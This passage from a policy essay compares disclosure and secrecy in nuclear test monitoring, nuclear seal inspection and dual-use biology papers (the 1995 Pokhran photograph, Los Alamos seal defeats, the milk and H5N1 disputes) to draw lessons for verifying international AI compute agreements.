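The committee also noted that American satellites and sensors monitor tests better than the treaty organisation's network does, but because their evidence is classified, the government cannot freely use it in diplomacy. Every member can examine the international network's evidence, so the United States can use it to raise a suspicion without revealing its own sources. It could not do this in 1995, because the suspicious activity was preparation for a test and there was no explosion for the network to record.

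### The photograph of 1995

In late 1995 American satellites observed unusual activity at Pokhran, the desert site where India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. In declassified messages published by Burr (2013), analysts described what they saw as "clear as mud". Ambassador Frank Wisner met the principal secretary to India's prime minister, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire". President Clinton also telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao. The detail about the photograph comes from a memoir by the American diplomat Strobe Talbott, not from the declassified documents.

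The State Department wanted to keep the matter out of the press, but on 15 December the *New York Times* reported that the United States suspected India of preparing a test. The reporter had followed up a tip from an outside expert on nuclear proliferation, though some Indians believed the American government had planted the story.

India did not test. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who later reviewed the intelligence agencies' performance, said the disclosures had "probably averted a test". Many observers agreed, according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress.

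The declassified documents leave more doubt about whether American pressure prevented a test. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let his scientists prepare for a test without authorising one, and Burr confirms that Rao did this. Rao had mixed feelings about nuclear weapons and feared economic sanctions. American pressure probably strengthened his reluctance, but he might not have authorised a test even without it.

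### Why the 1998 tests came as a surprise

In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had promised to "induct" nuclear weapons, formed a government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. India announced tests on 11 and 13 May. When the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau asked how the US government had found out, her deputy said it had heard from CNN, according to a chapter of Talbott's memoir posted by Brookings (2016). The CIA's director said "We did not get it right. Period" in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998).

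India hid its preparations far better than in 1995. Burr attributes this to lessons from that year and earlier episodes. Best writes more cautiously that the American protest "may have" given India some insight into how the United States collected intelligence. At a press conference whose transcript the CIA (1998) published, Jeremiah accepted that showing people what you can see of their territory helps them to cover it up, but thought that the United States had suffered only "a little bit".

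When asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". The disclosure can explain only part of India's success, because India also took two precautions that did not depend on knowing what a satellite could photograph. Very few Indian officials knew of the plan, and Indian leaders assured American visitors that they would review their policy before doing anything drastic.

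The American half had several causes. Jeremiah mainly blamed the belief, shared by policymakers and analysts, that Indian politicians would behave like Western ones and drop an awkward campaign promise once in office. He also found that the agencies collected far more photographs than they could examine. Only one analyst regularly worked on the problem. After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts spend about five days on the old material, and they pieced together signs that something might be happening. Hindsight made this easier, since activity at the site had gone on for years, but India had evidently not hidden everything. Burr likewise concludes that satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analysed them in time.

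There were also political warnings. In August 1996, while out of office, Vajpayee asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy reported that he seemed to favour testing. But specialists at an American weapons laboratory doubted that India's scientists wanted to risk a failed test, and their view was influential. A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, 2006). Within days of the tests, the Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that analysts should have expected India both to test and to hide its preparations.

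The strongest evidence that the photograph was not decisive is that India's first test, in 1974, also surprised the United States, although nobody had shown India a photograph then. Two years before that test, State Department analysts had predicted that India could prepare one without American intelligence noticing, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. The official review attributed the 1974 failure to the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies, and follow-up recommendations included making sure that someone examined the photographs analysts had asked for. Richelson calls the explanations for the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar".

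Jeremiah's full report was still classified in 2006, so outsiders have not been able to check his judgement that the disclosure did little damage. He was also working for the CIA's director. But his account is more credible because he put more emphasis on the intelligence agencies' own mistakes than on a diplomat's disclosure, which they would have found convenient to blame. He also doubted that a timely warning would have stopped the 1998 tests.

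*India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) reported the next day that the intelligence agencies' failure to predict the blasts had raised doubts about whether the United States could police a test ban. The failure was poor evidence on that question, because a test ban relies mainly on recording explosions rather than predicting them. It is more relevant that outside seismic stations did not register the two further tests that India said it had held on 13 May.

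### A method's limits and a sensor's view

Latter's theory described a general limit of seismic monitoring. It followed from physics that Soviet scientists also knew, so they could have worked it out for themselves, and it did not reveal what any American instrument had recorded. Defenders could respond by building more stations and testing how well the method worked. The photograph, however, showed India what the Americans had noticed, which it could not have learned from a textbook. India knew what its engineers had been doing at Pokhran, so it could compare the two and draw conclusions about what to hide next time.

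Showing the photograph had a drawback, as exposing Swire's concealed camera did, but it may still have been the right decision. Jeremiah argued that intelligence is valuable because governments can use it to achieve their aims, and that officials who reveal one kind of evidence should then prepare to look for other kinds. He added that they need not show everything they have. If Wisner had delivered the 1995 warning without the photograph, India would still have learned that the United States was suspicious, but it would have learned less about why and might have found the warning easier to dismiss.

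A verifier of AI compute would face the same choice if satellites or informants revealed an undeclared data centre. It could reduce the conflict by relying first on jointly owned sensors whose detection rates are public, as the seismic network's are. A state could then challenge a suspicious reading without exposing its own spies. Publishing that a power sensor misses some kinds of work would help all parties decide how many other checks they need, but showing a state which readings made its data centre look suspicious would mainly help it avoid producing them again.

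Daley proposes testing AI verification "without publishing an evasion manual". The parties would agree in advance on what kind of evader to consider, and independent teams would repeat the tests. For the most sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods confidential and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The National Academies made a similar division between what they kept confidential and what they published, but their committee served a single government. A panel for an AI agreement between the United States and China would need members from both countries who could see the same secret evidence. It would also need confidentiality rules like those that bind nuclear inspectors.

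## Seals and confidentiality in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors rely on seals to show whether anyone has opened a container while they were away. Starting in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated every seal it studied, including dozens in use for nuclear material. The team published the overall results but withheld most of the detail. There is little public evidence that seals improved much as a result. Inspectors also keep secrets on behalf of the states they inspect. They have good reasons to do so, but those reasons do not justify hiding faults in the inspectors' own equipment.

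### What a seal does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors cannot watch every container, so they measure the contents, attach a seal and return later to check it. If the seal is intact, they can assume that nobody has opened the container and do not have to measure everything again.

As Johnston (2006) explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a seal only leaves evidence that someone got in. It does not resist entry like a lock or alert anyone like an alarm. It can be easy to break, as long as it is hard to repair or replace unnoticed. One of the IAEA's main seals is a coin-sized metal device, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspectors also seal the housings of cameras and other instruments, so a weak seal can undermine the evidence from a good camera.

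Seals have to work in much harder conditions under a treaty than in ordinary security. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) point out that a company guarding its own material owns the building and worries about a few thieves. Under a treaty, the possible cheat is a state that owns both the building and the material and can keep inspectors out most of the time. Its staff may also attach the seals themselves while the inspectors watch. Johnston's team found that few seals, if any, were designed with a dishonest installer in mind.

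### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston, a physicist, led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos from 1992 and later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and reseal or replace it without the usual inspection detecting it. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported that the team had defeated all 94 seal designs it had studied, using cheap and simple methods.

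By 2006 the team had closely studied 244 seal designs and defeated all of them. Of these, 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each seal.

| Measure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals did no better than mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the damage was visible.

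The team also found that about 60% of its 393 attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. Most of these countermeasures changed how people installed and checked a seal rather than the seal itself. More than a quarter of the attacks had countermeasures that were harder or more expensive to apply, and the remaining 10% to 13% had no practical countermeasure.

The evidence behind these totals varies in quality. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team confirmed 7% of the attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in less formal tests. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing was enough to convince the users. The team judged the remaining 34% successful from its own experience. It was also developing its own seals, which gave it a reason to stress the faults of existing ones.

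The times are for a well-practised attacker, which is a fair assumption about a state because it can practise for as long as it likes. A more important limitation is that the team tested seals on their own, while a nuclear site may also have cameras, guards and other sensors. The results show that a seal is weak evidence by itself, but they do not show that a state could easily remove nuclear material unnoticed.

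### What the team published and withheld

Los Alamos made the overall result public, announcing in a 1997 press release that its researchers had defeated every seal they had studied. In their 1996 paper, Johnston and Garcia gave what they called "generic findings" and invited people with a legitimate interest in security to ask for more. The team's summary tables give totals and averages without linking an attack to a named product.

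In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia recommend giving the client a full report, with demonstrations and samples of attacked seals. They also recommend a separate summary without sensitive details, so that others can judge how thorough the work was. The 2006 figures do this well by giving the number of attacks the team tested blind and the number it only judged successful. Readers can therefore assess the claim without learning how to repeat the attacks.

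Johnston later proposed a scoring system for such decisions in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*. The finder of a flaw scores 18 factors and calculates the total as a percentage of the maximum 2,800 points. Above 75%, Johnston recommends publishing enough for a qualified reader to repeat the attack. Scores between 60% and 67% favour publishing the flaw without useful details, and scores between 34% and 59% favour telling only security professionals. Below 12%, the finder should tell nobody. A flaw scores lower if it is dangerous, expensive to fix or present in equipment already in wide use, and higher if it is obvious or if defenders do not understand their equipment.

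Johnston applied the system to the team's discovery that an attacker could make civilian satellite-navigation receivers report false positions. The score was 69%, which supported the team's earlier decision to publish some details. Of the 1,935 points, 485 came from users' poor understanding of the receivers and excessive trust in them. Without those points the score would have been 52%, and the system would have recommended telling only security professionals.

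TEE.fail would score low on some of these factors and high on others. The affected processors were in wide use and had no fix, which favours discretion, but many services trusted them far too much, which favours publication. Johnston concedes that the weights are open to debate and warns that "quantified ambiguity is still ambiguity". The system is more useful for listing questions than for settling disputes.

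### Secrecy in place of repairs

Johnston argues that secrecy is rarely a good long-term way to protect anything, because people and organisations keep secrets badly. In his experience, managers who depend on secrecy respond to a private warning by hoping that nobody else will find the flaw. Sometimes only public pressure makes them act, particularly in government.

Other motives delay repairs. Managers may see a repair as an admission of earlier negligence, and some blame the people who found the problem. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are distressed by an attack, relax when they hear that the remedy is simple, and then never apply it. Manufacturers avoid publicising countermeasures because they fear buyers will notice the weakness.

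These habits help explain why publishing only general results achieved so little. Johnston writes that vague warnings rarely lead to repairs, and that managers usually want a detailed description or a demonstration before they will acknowledge a problem. After well over a decade of publishing such findings, Johnston and Warner concluded in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010) that many seal programmes, including nuclear ones, were still largely for show.

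More recent accounts also suggest slow progress. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes work at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, on a seal that turns brown if someone tampers with it. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reports that the IAEA is concerned that someone could bypass and repair its existing devices, or counterfeit them. The agency may have changed its procedures without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Los Alamos work achieved. Even so, publication did not lead to the quick fixes it often does in software.

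The team did not need to publish its methods. It could demonstrate the attack privately to an inspectorate, including any manager who needed to see it, and publicly announce that it had done so, with a date by which it expected a response. Member states could then ask what the inspectorate had changed.

### What inspectors have to keep secret

Inspection agreements impose strict confidentiality to protect sensitive information about the inspected state, not to conceal faulty seals. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153 (1972), requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information it learns. The agency may share what it learns about a state only with its Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their work, except that it may publish summaries of the state's nuclear material if the Board decides to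 and the state agrees.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an annex on confidentiality. The organisation that carries out the treaty may require only the information it needs. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes over breaches.

A chemical company could lose trade secrets if inspectors disclosed them. Details of where a state stores nuclear material could help thieves, and information about a warhead could help another country build one. Few states would admit inspectors without confidentiality protections. AI companies would need similar protections for their models and their customers' data.

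The confidentiality rules in INFCIRC/153 are mainly meant to protect what the agency learns about a state, not to protect the agency from embarrassment over its own weaknesses. The chemical weapons annex goes further by allowing the organisation's director-general to treat information as confidential if disclosing it could damage a state or the mechanisms for carrying out the treaty. This could include a flaw in an inspection device.

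Such a rule makes sense while the organisation repairs the device, but it could also let the organisation conceal a failure it has no plan to fix. An AI agreement could protect a state's own information indefinitely but limit how long equipment faults can be kept secret.

The two kinds of secret are not always easy to separate, because keeping a legitimate secret can also hide possible weaknesses in an inspection. In a 2010 exercise, Britain played a nuclear-armed state and Norway sent the inspectors. The hosts refused to discuss how they had built a container, because that information was sensitive. Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the inspectors therefore could not judge how well their seals or radiation detector would work on it.

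### A device that both sides have to trust

The same conflict arises when inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear warhead. A full radiation measurement could reveal secrets about the weapon, so the host fears that the inspectors' instrument will record too much. If the host supplies the instrument instead, the inspectors fear that it will show whatever the host wants.

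An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check an object against a standard agreed in advance without seeing the measurements, because it displays only yes or no. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing one together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the method and the first trial. A detector measures the radiation from a container, and an electronic unit checks whether it matches the declared material. The unit shows a green or red light and immediately deletes the data. Each country built a prototype, and both prototypes worked in a mock dismantlement in Norway in 2009 that used a substitute radioactive source. They later tested the system on real plutonium at a site in Scotland.

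When the device shows inspectors only a coloured light, they cannot examine the measurement to check whether the result is right, so they have to trust the device. The two governments therefore call joint design "essential". They recommend that treaty partners agree on what data the device will collect, how it will analyse them, and every aspect of the hardware and software.

Under joint design, the host cannot refuse to explain a circuit, and the inspectors cannot include a sensor that the host does not know about. Both sides have the same plans, so if one side's engineers find a flaw, the other side may find it too. An inspectorate therefore cannot expect to protect the device by keeping its weaknesses secret from the host. The host can still keep the device's measurements secret, and the inspectors can conceal which parts they will examine.

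Random selection by inspectors can be a strong safeguard against tampering. The British and Norwegian device uses interchangeable modules that inspectors can take away and check. Suppose the host supplies five copies of a module and has rigged one. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other four apart. The host succeeds only if the inspectors pick the rigged copy for the measurement, a one in five chance. Rigging more copies does not help, because the inspectors would then take at least one of them apart. This works even if the host knows the whole procedure, but only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged module.

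The hardest part is recognising a barrier that inspectors can trust. The 2009 exercise did not test whether inspectors could authenticate equipment supplied by the host. In 2015 the two governments described their barrier as a research tool and called authentication elaborate and time-consuming. Johnston and Warner doubt that inspectors could ever trust a barrier that the inspected state builds, controls and operates. Designing the barrier jointly addresses part of this objection, because inspectors then know what it should contain, but the host may still have custody of it between inspections.

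The British and Norwegian researchers could discuss these problems openly because no treaty relied on their device. They also built it from ordinary commercial components, so their experience supports the proposals for openly designed AI verification hardware made of simple parts.

### The case for leaving evaders unsure

Johnston, a strong critic of secrecy, also explains why it is sometimes necessary. A software company can send customers a fix over the internet, but a seal manufacturer may sell through several dealers and not know who uses its products, and new hardware takes a long time to develop and install. Publishing a working attack on a widely used seal would therefore give evaders an advantage that inspectors could not quickly remove. For the 60% of attacks with cheap countermeasures, however, the attack needs to stay secret only until inspectors have changed their procedures.

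Uncertainty about the chance of getting caught can also deter cheating. Suppose a state gains one unit if it cheats successfully and loses four if it is caught. On average, it gains from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If the state thinks this chance is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, its average estimate is 25%, so it will not cheat. Publishing the true figure would remove this deterrent if the figure is 5% and strengthen it if the figure is 45%. Johnston and Warner accept that weak security can discourage attackers by looking strong, "at least for a while".

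The bluff works only while the state cannot test the equipment itself. A state can buy commercial seals and practise defeating them in private, and Johnston and Garcia noted that most manufacturers gave samples away. Once the state knows that the true figure is 5%, secrecy misleads only the other parties. But practice will not reveal which seals inspectors plan to examine most closely, or what other evidence they will compare them with. Inspectors should keep those plans secret because disclosing them would put inspectors at a disadvantage, as showing India a satellite photograph did to the United States.

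An inspectorate should tell its inspectors how its seals can fail, even though doing so makes a leak more likely. Johnston argues that they need this knowledge in detail, along with training and practice, to notice tampering. The knowledge could leak because an international inspectorate employs people from many countries, including some that it inspects. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2005 that the IAEA did little or no background checking of its employees. But a leak may tell a capable state only what it has already learned from its own experiments, while an untrained inspector may accept a tampered seal on every visit.

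## Biology papers that US officials wanted withheld or cut

US officials tried to keep biology papers, or parts of them, out of scientific journals in 2005 and 2011, but the journals eventually published them in full. The 2005 paper described weaknesses in the American milk supply. It is the closer parallel to a broken verification check, because the weaknesses already existed and companies could fix them. The 2011 dispute was about experiments that made a dangerous flu virus spread more easily, so publishing the method might have helped somebody create a new threat.

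### The milk supply paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford University, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists poisoned part of the milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in late May 2005. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withhold it.

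Wein said he had discussed the work with the dairy industry and with officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security the autumn before the request, which came late. After those discussions, a health official asked to see the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing and assumed there was no problem. On 30 May he described the scenario in the *New York Times*, so delaying the paper withheld its details but not its main idea.

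The journal waited about a month while the Academy's officers met government agencies, then published the paper without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, wrote in an editorial that he could find nothing in it important to a terrorist that was not already on the web. He added that many of the government's food protection guidelines were voluntary, so a public warning might persuade more companies to follow them. The health department still disagreed, and its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences. That complaint is reasonable, and a verifier could make the same one about a university team that publishes a way to defeat a chip's security.

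The Academy did not always favour openness. A few years earlier, it and its sister academies had withheld part of their own report on agricultural bioterrorism. Government departments had reviewed the report, but the academies made the decision themselves, according to *Experts call for national plan to cope with agricultural bioterrorism* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

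### Repairs that the authors could not see

Wein argued that publishing weaknesses lets the public put pressure on slow policymakers. He told Check (2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*) that industry and government had made "no perceptible move" towards treating food as a security problem.

The dairy industry had already been making changes out of public view. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had raised this threat with the industry in 2002 and that the two had worked on it ever since. David Acheson, an FDA official, describes a confidential 2004 report to dairy companies about their weaknesses, and says that the report and continuing talks led to changes that made the milk supply more secure. In a rejoinder posted by the Federation of American Scientists,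 two critics of the paper, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, cited an internal document indicating that milk processors had quietly strengthened pasteurisation, one of Wein's main recommendations, about a year before the paper appeared.

The confidential warning therefore seems to have led to most of the known repairs. Detlefsen had an interest in reassuring milk buyers, but Leitenberg and Smith did not, and their account agrees with his. Some processors may have acted only after the paper came out, and outsiders cannot tell how many did.

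Secrecy also did harm by leaving Wein and Liu to work from outdated information. Detlefsen says the industry pointed out flaws in the paper to Wein, but he concedes that two government studies supporting a more reassuring estimate were not public. Alberts learned of the improvements only in the meetings that followed Simonson's objection, and then acknowledged that the country might be safer than the paper estimated. If officials had told Wein about the improvements in the autumn of 2004, he could have corrected the paper before it alarmed anyone.

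The FDA had a similar problem. Its more detailed assessments of food security were classified, so it could not easily share them with the companies it was trying to help. It responded by training companies to do their own assessments. A verifier that classified what it knew about a chip's flaws would have the same difficulty sharing it with inspectors who lacked clearance.

### The bird flu papers

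Two days after the milk paper appeared, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity held its first meeting. The US government had created the board to advise on legitimate research that people might misuse. Its most contentious case came in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread readily from person to person.

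The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board judged that the possible benefits to vaccines and monitoring of wild viruses did not justify the danger of misuse. It also worried, though less, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

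*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. The health department accepted the board's advice and passed the request to the journals. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls this request unprecedented in scientific research.

In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research. The pause lasted about a year and gave governments time to review their safety rules, but it did not apply to the two finished papers.

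After a February meeting of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The US government then asked its board to look at revised versions of the papers, which contained more information about how the altered viruses spread. At the end of March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

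The board's official reason was that the revised papers made the research look less dangerous than it had first seemed. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce a vote in favor. If the members heard mainly from one side, their vote is weaker evidence that publishing was safe, though the majority may still have been right.

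### Why nobody could make redaction work

The board had wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the missing details. Ken Berns, a member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for passing them on and no agency was willing to take on the job. An agency would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, check what they did with the information and settle appeals from those it refused. Countries with outbreaks, some of which had supplied the virus samples that such research depends on, had a strong claim to the details and little reason to accept an American list of approved readers.

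Export-control law made the problem worse. American rules generally exempt openly published research. If a journal withheld the methods, that exemption might no longer apply, and sending them to a scientist abroad could require a licence. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence even to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

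People outside the research team also already knew the results. Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors, reviewers and board members had since read the drafts. These readers would still have had the full drafts if a passage had been cut from the printed article.

A verifier that withheld the details of a broken chip would face similar obstacles. Its staff would come from several countries, and the details might count as controlled technology because the chip itself does. The parties to an AI agreement could decide in advance who may receive details of the method and who will store them, and could also arrange the necessary export licences ahead of time. The flu board tried to work out such an arrangement during a dispute, while two journals were waiting.

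### Information hazards

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Publishing such information may still be justified, since the benefits may outweigh the risk. He also distinguished several ways information can do harm, and people on both sides of these disputes often had different ones in mind.

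Redaction reduces data hazards, which come from specific details such as a laboratory method, but not idea hazards, which come from a general idea that someone can develop without the details. Even from a heavily cut version of the flu papers, readers would have learned that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals through the air, and a skilled laboratory might have needed little more encouragement to try it. Google's announcement that it had secret quantum circuits carried the same kind of risk.

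An attention hazard arises when publicity draws people to information they could already have found. Alberts argued that the milk paper contained nothing new, which addresses the worry about data but not the worry about attention. Detlefsen raised the worry about attention without using Bostrom's term. He wrote that the story had reached more than 500 newspapers, and warned of copycats who were not terrorists in the usual sense. His objection has some force, but it also counts against Simonson's request, because a government's attempt to suppress a paper also attracts publicity.

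In the flu case, the usefulness of the details was a stronger argument for full publication than the claim that nothing was new. Health workers who knew which changes made the virus more dangerous could look for them in birds and act early. Other scientists could check the results, and vaccine makers could prepare. Opponents replied that few countries monitored birds well enough to use such a warning, while a single misuse or accident might start a pandemic. Opponents had the better argument about the size of the possible harm, but supporters were right that a plan to share the details selectively was of little use if nobody could carry it out.

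### When the least cautious person decides

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. Even a group of careful and well-meaning people will therefore act too often, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

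Suppose five laboratories independently find the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten laboratories it is 65%. If the five voted instead and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong decision would be under 1%.

Bostrom and his co-authors therefore suggest that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement and not act on their own view alone. They can talk to the others, vote or hand the decision to an institution. The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Voting helps much less if they all share a mistaken belief, for example that only a state could repeat the work.

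Chainguard, for example, released the PHP2Shell fix early. Other companies with the same fix kept to the embargo, but doing so no longer protected anyone.

Requiring everyone's consent would produce the opposite error. Suppose publishing a warning about a chip would be useful, but five bodies can each block it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The warning then has a 41% chance of never being published. In an AI agreement, the chance would be higher because the vendor and the states that own the chips would also have selfish reasons to object. A small panel that decides by majority vote, with a deadline, would guard against both errors better than letting the finder decide alone or giving many bodies a veto.

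### US policy since the flu papers

Ehrlich (2014) found in *H5N1* that, two years after the papers came out, there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. The US government issued rules in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and combined them in a single policy in May 2024. That policy relied mainly on risk assessment. Scientists and their institutions had to identify risky projects, weigh the benefits and agree on precautions with their funding agency.

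On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Under a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began ending its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspending its support for the rest.

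The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body must review projects that might produce a prohibited result before they can be funded. A scientist whose work unexpectedly produces such a result must stop and report it within 24 hours, and failing to report can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, though the White House will set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

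The policy controls experiments much more tightly than papers. It lists an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, and a project's precautions may include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. But it only suggests that journals "consider" special reviews. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its summary that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work. The government has therefore not solved the problem of sharing a redacted method, and is instead trying to prevent experiments that would produce methods needing redaction.

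Scientists are divided about the new rules. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the rules' broad definitions would impede the country's response to infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. The government planned to start applying the rules in mid-November 2026. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

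### Where the comparison with verification fails

A method for making a virus more contagious gives its reader a new capability. The altered virus may not exist until someone follows the method, and defenders may need months to produce a vaccine. A flaw in a verification check, by contrast, exists before anyone reports it, and a state may already be exploiting it. Once the verifier learns of the flaw, it can stop trusting the affected chips and send inspectors the same week. Publication can therefore make the flaw much less useful to an evader, even if nobody can repair the chip.

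For the same reason, the 2026 approach to biology would be a mistake if applied to verification. Ending government funding for an experiment that would create a dangerous virus may prevent the virus from ever existing. But AI chips would still have flaws if governments stopped paying researchers to look for them, and only evaders would keep looking.

The difference is smaller for details of the method, which could give a company with smuggled chips a capability it lacked. But a verifier can act knowing only that forgery is possible, whereas a health worker looking for dangerous changes in bird flu has to know what those changes are. Withholding details would therefore hinder defenders less in verification than it would have in the flu case.
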